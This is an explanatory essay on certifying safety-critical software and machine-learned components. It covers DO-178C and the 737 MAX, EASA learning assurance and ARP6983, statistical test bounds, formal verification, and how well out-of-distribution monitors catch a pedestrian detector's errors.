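Unlike IEC 61508, DO-178C attaches no failure rates to its levels. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a mailing-list post by Holloway (2015) of NASA, quotes another passage from the standard. According to that passage, DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development measurements because the available methods do not deserve confidence.

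Littlewood finds this position uncomfortable because, he argues, readers of the guidelines can only assume that the recommended practices somehow justify 10⁻⁹ without measurement. He accepts that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient. There is little public data on how reliable the products of any particular process are, and even good data would give an average, from which the next product could differ. Ladkin writes more bluntly in his 2005 article that nobody has ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. His example is the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for rating software organisations. He thinks better of mathematical methods that demonstrably eliminate whole classes of errors, but thinks even those cannot support claims of ultra-low failure rates.

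Defenders of DO-178C point to its service record. Daniels and Tudor write that more than 27,000 commercial jets are in service, and that investigators have never attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C that failed to implement its requirements correctly. They consider nearly 30 years of this record sufficient evidence that the process works.

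Daniels was less certain a few years earlier. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), he calls the record "comforting and surprising" and admits that no public data show what defect rate level A achieves, or whether the levels differ. One published analysis of avionics code found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. He worries that the industry could drop a part of the process that matters because it doesn't know why the process works.

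Careful development may not be the only reason for aircraft software's good record. Daniels recalls a Boeing 777 that upset in flight near Perth after its air data unit failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, considers possible explanations for the record. Daniels quotes him as including safety culture, experience and conservatism, all of which a newcomer could lack while still meeting every objective.

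Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the record extraordinarily impressive and accept that some aircraft systems may have achieved ultra-high reliability. But they object to using the record as proof in advance that a new system will be that reliable. To justify that, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems actually achieved 10⁻⁹ and that they did so because they complied with the guidelines. Daniels and Tudor could then estimate the probability that the next aircraft will succeed too.

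The first step is already hard, because even a long service record is too short to demonstrate the target failure rate. Rushby and colleagues put the Airbus A320 series at over 62 million flights by 2014. At 90 minutes each, that is 93 million hours. If all those flights had used identical software and it had never failed catastrophically, the zero-failure bound would support a rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still roughly 30 times the target. Pooling many aircraft types would add hours but would give an average over different programs. The record is good evidence that careful development rarely leaves catastrophic coding faults, so it can support a fairly high t, but it doesn't provide a measured failure rate for level A software.

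### The 737 MAX

The service record excludes accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2019 that investigators suspected an automated anti-stall system, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), of pushing the noses down. MCAS had relied on a single faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the aircraft were about to stall.

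The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to Daniels and Tudor, the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements led to full nose-down trim after the sensor failed. The safety issues listed in the American regulator's review of the aeroplane (FAA, 2022) include the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands that MCAS gave after resetting, and how far MCAS could move the trim.

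In terms of the altitude-hold example, the code would have passed its tests. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* places the failure in requirements validation, because the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single sensor fault. There were organisational failures as well. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports an international panel's finding that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

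Earlier accidents followed the same pattern. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because a requirement allowed them to deploy only once both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. The aeroplane ran off the end of the runway. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* attributes all failures of modern aircraft to flaws in the validation of requirements and none to flaws in verification.

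This affects what t has to mean. Strigini and Povyakalo define a fault as anything that would make the software violate its safety requirements in use, but note that a subcontractor might prefer to count only departures from the written specification. On the subcontractor's definition, assessors could have given MCAS a high probability of having no faults, and the formula would have given a reassuring result about conformance to the specification rather than safety. To use the formula for safety, assessors must also be confident that the requirements are right, and that confidence depends on hazard analysis, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as "not an exact science".

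## What can a development process show about a learned component?

Careful development of ordinary software depends on comparing each engineering product with the one before it. For a learned component, some of these comparisons are impossible because one of the two products doesn't exist. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee to address this problem. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's 2021 gap analysis, explains why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI.

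### Where the process breaks down

Suppose the shuttle's engineers start from the requirement "detect pedestrians". A programmer could turn the altitude-hold requirement into code because it specified two altimeters and a difference of 200 feet. Nobody can write a similar rule for pedestrians, because it would have to use pixel values to include a child half hidden by a pushchair and exclude a face on a bus advertisement.

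The engineers can still specify how often the detector may be wrong. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider such a requirement relatively straightforward for object detection. But it doesn't specify the right answer for any particular image. Only the labels on the training and test images do that, and they cover a finite set of examples.

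Traceability fails next, because a reviewer can't point to the weights in the detector that recognise pushchairs the way they can point to the line in the altitude-hold software that compares the altimeters. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits any direct link from requirement to implementation. The check for innocuity is weaker too, because it looks for parts of a program that no requirement called for, and nobody can separate such parts from the rest of a network.

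Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. The altitude-hold rule needed four well-chosen tests, but a network exercises all its neurons (small computing units) to some degree on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. Researchers have proposed measures for networks, such as the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Bensalem and colleagues report that these measures correlate only weakly with defects, so raising them may not expose more faults.

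The effects of a change are also hard to contain. An engineer who replaces 200 feet with 150 can follow the traceability links to see what needs rechecking. Retraining a network can alter any of its weights, and each weight can affect the response to any image, so little of the old test evidence still applies. Delseny and colleagues add that learning is fundamentally stochastic, so repeating the same training may produce a different network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to show that their training process is reproducible, and it does not accept components that keep learning in service. If a developer retrains an existing network for a related task, nearly all of EASA's objectives for data, training and implementation apply again.

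Some learned components still have a specification. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, to replace a conventional algorithm that needed much more computation. Its engineers could in principle run the old algorithm to find the right answer for any input. EASA lets developers test such surrogate models, which imitate an existing calculation, entirely on data from a high-fidelity model. Developers of pedestrian detectors have no existing algorithm that can supply the right answers.

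### Can anyone believe that a network has no faults?

For conventional software, these checks support an estimate of t, the probability that the program has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. Bensalem and colleagues think ultra-high reliability is possible for conventional software, because specifications are available, but unlikely for learned components. They also think it improbable that a neural network for a real-world task is perfect, or even might be, because failures of neural networks are too easy to find.

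If t is zero, conservative Bayesian inference gives no useful prediction. After n successful trials, the formula for the chance of surviving m more reduces to

min over 0 < x < 1 of x^(m/n),

where x is again the chance that a faulty component would have passed the test. This can be arbitrarily close to zero, however long the test was. The assessor has to fall back on the ordinary testing bounds.

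A weaker belief than perfection might still help, such as 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in a hundred million. To support that confidence, an assessor would need evidence that the development process usually produces networks this good. Without that evidence, the assessor would be assuming the failure rate that the process was supposed to justify.

### What do the machine-learning standards require?

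EASA calls its replacement for conventional software assurance "learning assurance" and describes it in a concept paper (Issue 2, March 2024). Learning assurance aims to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance and copes with new inputs. The guidance is for aviation, but its main steps would apply equally well to the shuttle.

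Developers start by defining the operational design domain with parameters such as light, rain and speed. EASA suggests dividing each parameter into bands to form a grid, then counting the examples in each cell. With ten parameters and five bands each, the grid has 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million. Most of them will be empty unless the test set is enormous.

When developers evaluate the trained network, EASA asks them to cover all pairs of parameters. This example has only 1,125 pairs of bands, which is manageable. But a test set can include every pair and still contain no pedestrian in dark clothing on a wet road in front of oncoming headlights. The grid also omits anything the developers didn't choose as a parameter, and EASA acknowledges that codifying every possible background in an image is impossible.

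Under the data requirements, developers have to look for wrong labels, faulty sensors and biased sampling, and keep records that link each data set to its original source. These records replace some of the lost traceability by showing where the network came from, but they don't show why it gives a particular answer. Developers also have to check that the data follow the right distribution. Slides from a research project run by EASA describe a "notable lack of tools" for judging whether data are complete and representative.

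The test set must not contain any data points used to train or choose between models. This stops a network from scoring well by memorising the answers. It may not be enough for video, where successive frames count as different data points even if they are nearly identical.

Robustness tests then expose the network to sensor noise, to adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and to inputs from outside its domain. Developers repeat the main checks on the version that will run in service, because compressing a network to fit onboard hardware can change its behaviour. Their duties continue after deployment, and in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an applicant will detect declining performance and drift in the data.

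Four documents address related problems in cars and other autonomous systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a function has performance limits or an incomplete specification. A typical case is a camera system that works as built but misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600 calls for makers of autonomous products to provide a safety case, an assurance case about safety. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a guide to developing an assurance case for a machine-learning component, from safety requirements to deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the aviation committee drew on both UL 4600 and AMLAS.

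The committee's standard is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, gave a target publication date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

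| Document | Scope | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists or cooperates with people in aviation | Guidance, published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Proposed June 2026; comments closed in August |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed November 2025; responses to comments pending |
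| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Aviation components trained on labelled data before use | Draft |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles: hazards without a malfunction | Standard, published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, published 2024; not a full ISO standard |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Standard, first published 2020 and since revised |
| AMLAS | Machine learning in autonomous systems | University guidance, published 2021 |

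None of these documents guarantees that compliance will achieve a particular failure rate. EASA leaves applicants to define acceptable levels for the performance measures, because those levels depend on the use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA sets objectives but that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on the tools and methods for meeting them. Two developers could therefore meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

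The aviation documents also do not cover the most critical uses. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially reject applications with learned components at development assurance levels A or B, and the committee's members have not agreed on guidance for those levels. The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 goes no higher than level C, so its writers do not claim that it can justify a learned component whose failure could be catastrophic.

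The American regulator, the FAA, is instead concerned that the draft emphasizes development too much and evaluation of the finished network too little. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties that the FAA wants applicants to measure, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, and the sensitivity to small changes in the input. Measuring the expected error again raises the question of how much a test can prove.

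### How large a test set would be needed?

By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a network's error rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million independent samples from real use without a single error. One error raises the number to about 4.7 million.

A camera that takes 30 images a second collects three million in about 28 hours, but most of them are nearly identical to the images just before and after them. If the shuttle operator instead counted each pedestrian conflict as one independent sample, 100 shuttles with one conflict an hour each would need almost seven years to collect three million. Those samples would show a miss probability of 10⁻⁶ per conflict, which is still 100 times the shuttle's target.

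The labels also have to be very accurate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, 3 million samples contain 3,000 wrong labels. A network with an error rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ would make about three real errors on the same samples, and somebody would have to find those three among the thousands of apparent errors caused by wrong labels.

Developers can also weaken the test by repeating it on different versions. A version that narrowly fails to meet the requirement has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If developers test 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. To avoid this, they would need to test only one version or account for every attempt in the calculation.

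Statistical learning theory offers a way to use the training data too. A generalisation bound limits the difference between a network's error rate on the training data and its expected error rate on new data from the same distribution. EASA's objectives call for quantifiable bounds of this kind, and the agency gives a classic example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap G satisfies

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

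Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the complexity of the model family. It is the largest number of examples that the family could fit no matter how they were labelled. The bound is wide for complex models because a model that can fit any labels may only have memorised its training data.

With a dimension of one million, which is modest for a modern network, and 3 million training examples, the gap could be as large as 0.77 at 95 per cent confidence. Under this bound, a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on 77 per cent of new images. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 124 billion examples, and reducing it to 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 × 10¹⁹.

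EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless developers use an unreasonable amount of training data. It hopes for tighter bounds and meanwhile suggests ones that do not depend on the model's complexity. Developers can obtain these from a large separate test set, which in practice means going back to testing. All of these bounds still require the data to come from the same distribution as real use.

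### What does formal verification prove?

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. Given an image x and a small number ε, the verifier tries to show that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel,

where f(x) is the network's answer. A successful proof covers every one of these altered images, including any that an attacker might construct to fool the network.

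Some verifiers translate the network into a set of mathematical constraints and search for a counterexample. They can either find one or prove that none exists, but the search quickly requires too much computation. Others calculate limits on what each neuron can produce. Suppose a neuron outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier uses these limits to calculate the limits for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the network's output. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still above the highest possible score for any other answer, the verifier has proved robustness. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the limits usually become looser from layer to layer.

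Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that methods based on such limits could handle networks of up to 10,000 hidden neurons, whereas state-of-the-art networks had at least several million. However, tools in the field's annual competition have proved local properties of some image classifiers with millions of weights. The size of network a tool can handle depends on the network's structure and on how much of the image may change. For larger networks, researchers often estimate robustness by sampling, which gives a statistical result instead of a proof.

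Even a complete proof of local robustness would not show that the shuttle can detect pedestrians. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only images very close to the ones chosen for it. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than a typical ε, so the new image needs its own proof. Robustness can also conflict with accuracy, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, so making a network easier to verify may make it less accurate.

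The engineers want the network to give the right answer for every image in its domain. They can't state this property formally because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which is also why they couldn't write the original requirement. Researchers can estimate overall reliability by combining local results with data on how often different inputs occur, but that estimate again depends on sampling the right inputs.

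Proof is more useful for surrogate models. Engineers could try to show that a small network like the cruise-altitude adviser never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, for any combination of weight, temperature and speed in its permitted range. They would need no labelled examples to prove this safety property. But most proposals for learned components in critical systems involve perception or other tasks that nobody knows how to program.

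### What is a process worth without a failure rate?

SAE International and EUROCAE say that the draft ARP6983 / ED-324 takes a systematic approach to limiting development errors and unintended behaviour, and that excluding the most critical uses guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. This is a limited claim, because a process can do both without anyone knowing the resulting failure rate.

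EASA's list of data errors includes several that could easily affect the shuttle. The developers might train the detector with one camera and equip the vehicles with another. They might collect all their images in one city, or delete unusual images as mistakes when these were the rare cases the detector most needed to learn. A team that follows the guidance has to look for each of these problems before the shuttle carries passengers. Finding one makes the shuttle safer, even if nobody can calculate by how much.

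Good records also give an assessor something specific to challenge. If the assessor asks how many test images show wheelchair users at dusk and the answer is eleven, the developers have to collect more, restrict the service to daylight or explain why eleven are enough. With only an overall accuracy score, the assessor might never discover the shortage. After an accident, the same records help investigators establish which data and which version of the network were involved.

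Process evidence and test evidence also complement each other. A test result can't show that its samples were independent, correctly labelled and representative, and much of learning assurance consists of checking that they were. These checks can make a claim of 10⁻⁶ from 3 million samples much more credible, but they can't make the same samples support a claim of 10⁻⁸.

Defenders of DO-178C could cite its decades of service, but learning assurance has no comparable record yet. The FAA plans to build one gradually, starting with less critical functions, and has approved a method for showing that the cruise-altitude adviser complies with its rules. The adviser is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Years of good altitude advice would provide little evidence about the reliability of a pedestrian detector built under the same guidance, because engineers can check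 the adviser against a conventional algorithm but have no equivalent check for the detector.

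## How reliably can out-of-distribution detectors catch a network's errors?

No development process can yet justify a very low failure rate for a pedestrian detector, so the shuttle's engineers might try to catch its errors as they happen. A monitor can do this without a second sensor, using the network's own inputs, internal state or outputs. The best-known monitors of this kind are out-of-distribution detectors, which try to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Networks usually do worse on such inputs, so an unusual image is a reason to distrust the network's answer.

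### Three different targets

People often use "out-of-distribution" for three different problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes them using examples from a traffic-sign recogniser. If a car built for Europe meets a Chinese sign, it has left its operational design domain. A rare European sign belongs to that domain, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score.

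Engineers write down the operational design domain, so an ordinary program can check parts of it, but the training data may not match that domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, defined a domain for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Only about 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images in a public data set for this task fell inside the domain.

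It is hard to say what counts as an out-of-distribution input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With each increase in brightness, a network's accuracy fell, from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. Nobody can say at which step the pictures left the training distribution. A monitor that rejected all the pictures at the first increase would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

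Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should instead detect inputs that the network gets wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope inputs. This target is unambiguous whenever the right answer is known, and it depends on the network, so retraining changes it. Some of these inputs are not unusual. For example, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's alarm threshold, adopts the same target. The shuttle's engineers would narrow it to errors that endanger someone.

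### How monitors score an image

Nearly all these monitors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, but they differ in what they measure.

The simplest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), summed over all classes j.

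If a network's raw outputs are 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background", softmax gives a 94 per cent probability of a pedestrian. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is too low. But the probabilities have to add up to one, so the network divides them among its known classes even when the image shows something else, and networks often assign very high probabilities to wrong answers. Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw outputs, so 14, 11 and 10 would give the same 94 per cent. A variant called the energy score retains information about that level by using the logarithm of the sum of exponentials in softmax's denominator, which is 4.1 in the first case and 14.1 in the second.

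An object detector assigns confidence only to the boxes it draws, so its confidence is of little use when it misses a pedestrian and draws no box. Zimmermann and colleagues call these misses silent failures.

Other monitors measure distance from the training data. They usually do so inside the network, where intermediate layers have turned the image into a list of numbers called features. One common method calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix S of the features for each class, then the Mahalanobis distance of a new feature list v:

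d = √[(v − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ)].

One detector measures how far an image's features deviate from their typical values, relative to each feature's normal spread. If two features vary independently, one by about 0.1 and the other by about 2, a deviation of 1 is ten times the normal spread for the first and half of it for the second. Another detector measures the distance to one of the nearest training images, such as the fifth closest. Either distance can be misleadingly small if the network has ignored whatever makes the image unusual.

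A monitor can also record activation patterns. The Outside-the-Box method records the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data. These ranges define a box, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new image falls outside it. If a feature ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 for pedestrians, a value of 3.4 would trigger the alarm. A single odd training image can stretch the box, so Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out when building it. On average, a simple version of the monitor then caught 77 per cent of errors, up from 75 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

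An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. If four of five networks detect a pedestrian and the fifth doesn't, the disagreement is a sign that the answer is uncertain. Running five networks takes about five times the computation of running one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, which it runs repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that learned from the same images can easily make the same mistake.

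Finally, engineers can train a second network to predict when the first will fail. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues add different amounts of haze and blur to road-sign images and measure a classifier's accuracy at each combination. They label conditions as fit for normal driving if accuracy is over 70 per cent, as fit for reduced speed if it is between 40 and 70 per cent, and as a reason to stop if it is lower. The monitor learns to assign these labels to new images. Because all images with the same haze and blur get the same label, the monitor learns how risky the conditions are, rather than whether the classifier has misread a particular sign.

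Zimmermann and colleagues label each image according to whether the detector missed anyone in it. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, by converting each set into a list of 64 numbers and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training raises the cosine when the detector has found everyone and lowers it when the detector has missed someone.

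### How researchers measure a monitor

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of bad inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good inputs that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. Making a monitor more sensitive raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so neither is very informative without the other.

Researchers often fix either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate and report the other. To find the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection, they choose the threshold at which the monitor flags 95 per cent of the bad inputs, then measure the share of good inputs it flags. The usual abbreviation, FPR95, can be confusing because many papers count familiar inputs as the positives. In those papers, it means the share of out-of-distribution inputs the monitor accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of the familiar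 ones.

Another common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Both measures are too coarse for the shuttle. Without a monitor, it has 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of them would leave 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 500 times the target. A high AUROC can hide a similar problem. Suppose a monitor separates good from bad inputs perfectly, except that it scores one bad input in 1,000 as safer than every good one. Its AUROC is 0.999, but to detect 99.99 per cent of bad inputs it would also have to raise an alarm for every good input.

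### What would a perfect out-of-distribution detector miss?

Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting unusual inputs is a good substitute for detecting errors. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of out-of-distribution images. Three sets contained objects from classes the network wasn't trained on, three contained familiar images made brighter, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered by an attacker to cause errors. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

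Because Guérin and colleagues knew the origin of every image, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected all the out-of-distribution images and accepted all the others. In at least half of the scenarios with unknown classes, this detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network also got familiar images wrong. It did worse on the altered images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. The researchers then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the task was to catch errors or to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at the other task.

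The 7 per cent figure depends heavily on the share of unusual images in the test. The CIFAR-10 network gets 6.3 per cent of familiar images wrong. In a test of 20,000 images, half showing familiar objects and half unknown ones, it makes 630 errors on the familiar objects and 10,000 on the unknown ones, so the perfect detector catches 94 per cent of its errors. If only one image in 1,000 shows an unknown object, which seems more realistic for a street, the perfect detector catches under 2 per cent. Unusual inputs may still cause a large share of the dangerous errors, but that claim would need evidence.

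### Can a monitor learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Real detectors are not perfect, and there are theoretical limits on how good they can become. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied these limits. Their longer follow-up paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the results. The difficulty is that the monitor learns only from familiar examples but has to recognise everything else. If α is the share of inputs in use that are out-of-distribution, and one ignores errors in classifying the familiar inputs, the monitor's risk is

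(1 − α) · (share of familiar inputs rejected) + α · (share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted).

Detection is learnable if, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, the same method is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible risk as training examples increase.

Fang and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones for every combination of the two, because they may overlap. Even without overlap, the task is still impossible under some conditions. Suppose the training data contain no pedestrian in a carnival costume. Such people may be rare members of the familiar distribution, or they may be out-of-distribution. The training data are the same in both cases, so the monitor has to give the same answer, and it will be wrong in one of them.

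Fang and colleagues show that out-of-distribution detection is learnable under certain restrictions. If familiar and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection if and only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital images technically satisfy this condition, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee that holds only as the data grow without limit is of little practical help. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, a single classifier must be nearly optimal for every out-of-distribution source that could accompany the same familiar data. Detection is also learnable when out-of-distribution images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that a universal detection algorithm should not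 be expected.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two. The monitor can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an out-of-distribution input, and it will raise fewer false alarms as the examples fill the familiar region. Certain assumptions about how smoothly the probabilities vary also make detection learnable.

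These results help explain why monitors do well on benchmarks that mix very different images, such as house numbers and photographs of animals. For street scenes, nobody knows of a minimum gap between images of ordinary pedestrians and images of unusual ones. A monitor could also need an enormous number of examples. If familiar inputs fill a region ten times as wide as the gap in each direction, covering that region takes more than 10²⁰ examples, even with only 20 features. Even a monitor that met all the conditions would accept familiar images that the network gets wrong.

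### Runways and missed pedestrians

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each of the three targets and tested them on runway detection. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. The second checked whether an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges were within the normal range for the training images. The third was a box monitor on the runway detector's internal features. The detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways it had not seen in training.

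| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Share of all images rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 22.8% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20.3% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| Box monitor on features | 19.8% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 48.0% | 40.8% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8 per cent of the images. Rejecting that share at random would have caught about 40.8 per cent of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The box monitor was the most selective, catching almost twice as many errors as rejecting the same number of images at random would have. However, Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification, and the first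 one is meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach even if the detector handles them correctly.

They also tested images with added noise, fog, blur or brightness, at three levels of severity. In six of these 15 conditions, the out-of-distribution monitor left no errors by rejecting at least 99.8 per cent of the images. That may be the right response to a broken camera, but it doesn't show that the monitor can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

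Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on the 2,693 photographs in which the detector had found only 64.3 per cent of the people. At a threshold with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the monitor accepted images in which the detector had found 84.5 per cent of the people. Three standard out-of-distribution methods raised the figure only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent. Their AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54, close to guessing, compared with 0.93 for the new monitor. The comparison favours the new monitor because it learned from labelled failures and the standard methods did not. A simpler network that used the DINO features and the failure labels reached 69.1 per cent.

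The advantage shrank in unfamiliar conditions. For images with rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised the figure from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six sets of unusual images, which also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85 per cent for new visual domains too, but its results table contradicts this.

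### How close is this to 99.99 per cent?

By a rough estimate from Zimmermann and colleagues' figures, the rejected images contained at least two-thirds of the people the detector missed. The detector found about 6,930 of the 10,777 people and missed 3,847. Even if everyone it found was in accepted images, those images contained at most about 8,200 people, of whom it missed about 1,270. At least about 2,580 of the missed people must therefore have been in rejected images.

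A monitor with coverage of two-thirds would cut the shuttle's rate of dangerous failures from 10⁻⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With the 48 per cent coverage from the runway study, the rate would fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. These monitors would reduce the rate by a factor of two or three, but the shuttle needs a reduction by a factor of 10,000.

The comparison is imperfect because both studies count errors in single images, whereas the shuttle's coverage is measured over whole conflicts. A monitor has several chances to catch an error in each conflict. If it caught each bad image independently with a probability of 48 per cent, it would have a 99.99 per cent chance of catching at least one in 15. But the monitor's misses, like the detector's, tend to occur on successive images. The runway monitors also rejected 39 per cent of the images that the detector got right, so a shuttle that stopped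 at every alarm would hardly move.

### The false-alarm budget

The shuttle processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, nearly all of them without error. A monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which looks respectable in a research paper, would therefore raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. The shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian in a conflict once in 10,000 hours, so the monitor would raise about 18 million false alarms for each of these dangerous failures.

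Suppose the operator tolerates one needless stop in 100 hours. The shuttle processes 3.6 million images in that time, so if every alarm stops the vehicle, the false-alarm rate can be at most

1 / 3,600,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per image,

which is 180,000 times lower than 5 per cent.

An obvious remedy is to stop only when the alarm persists. If false alarms on successive images are independent, the chance that a given image starts a run of at least k alarms is 0.95 × 0.05ᵏ. Requiring three alarms in a row would then cut needless stops to about four an hour. Requiring five would cut them to one in 94 hours, and requiring six to one in about 1,900 hours, well within the budget.

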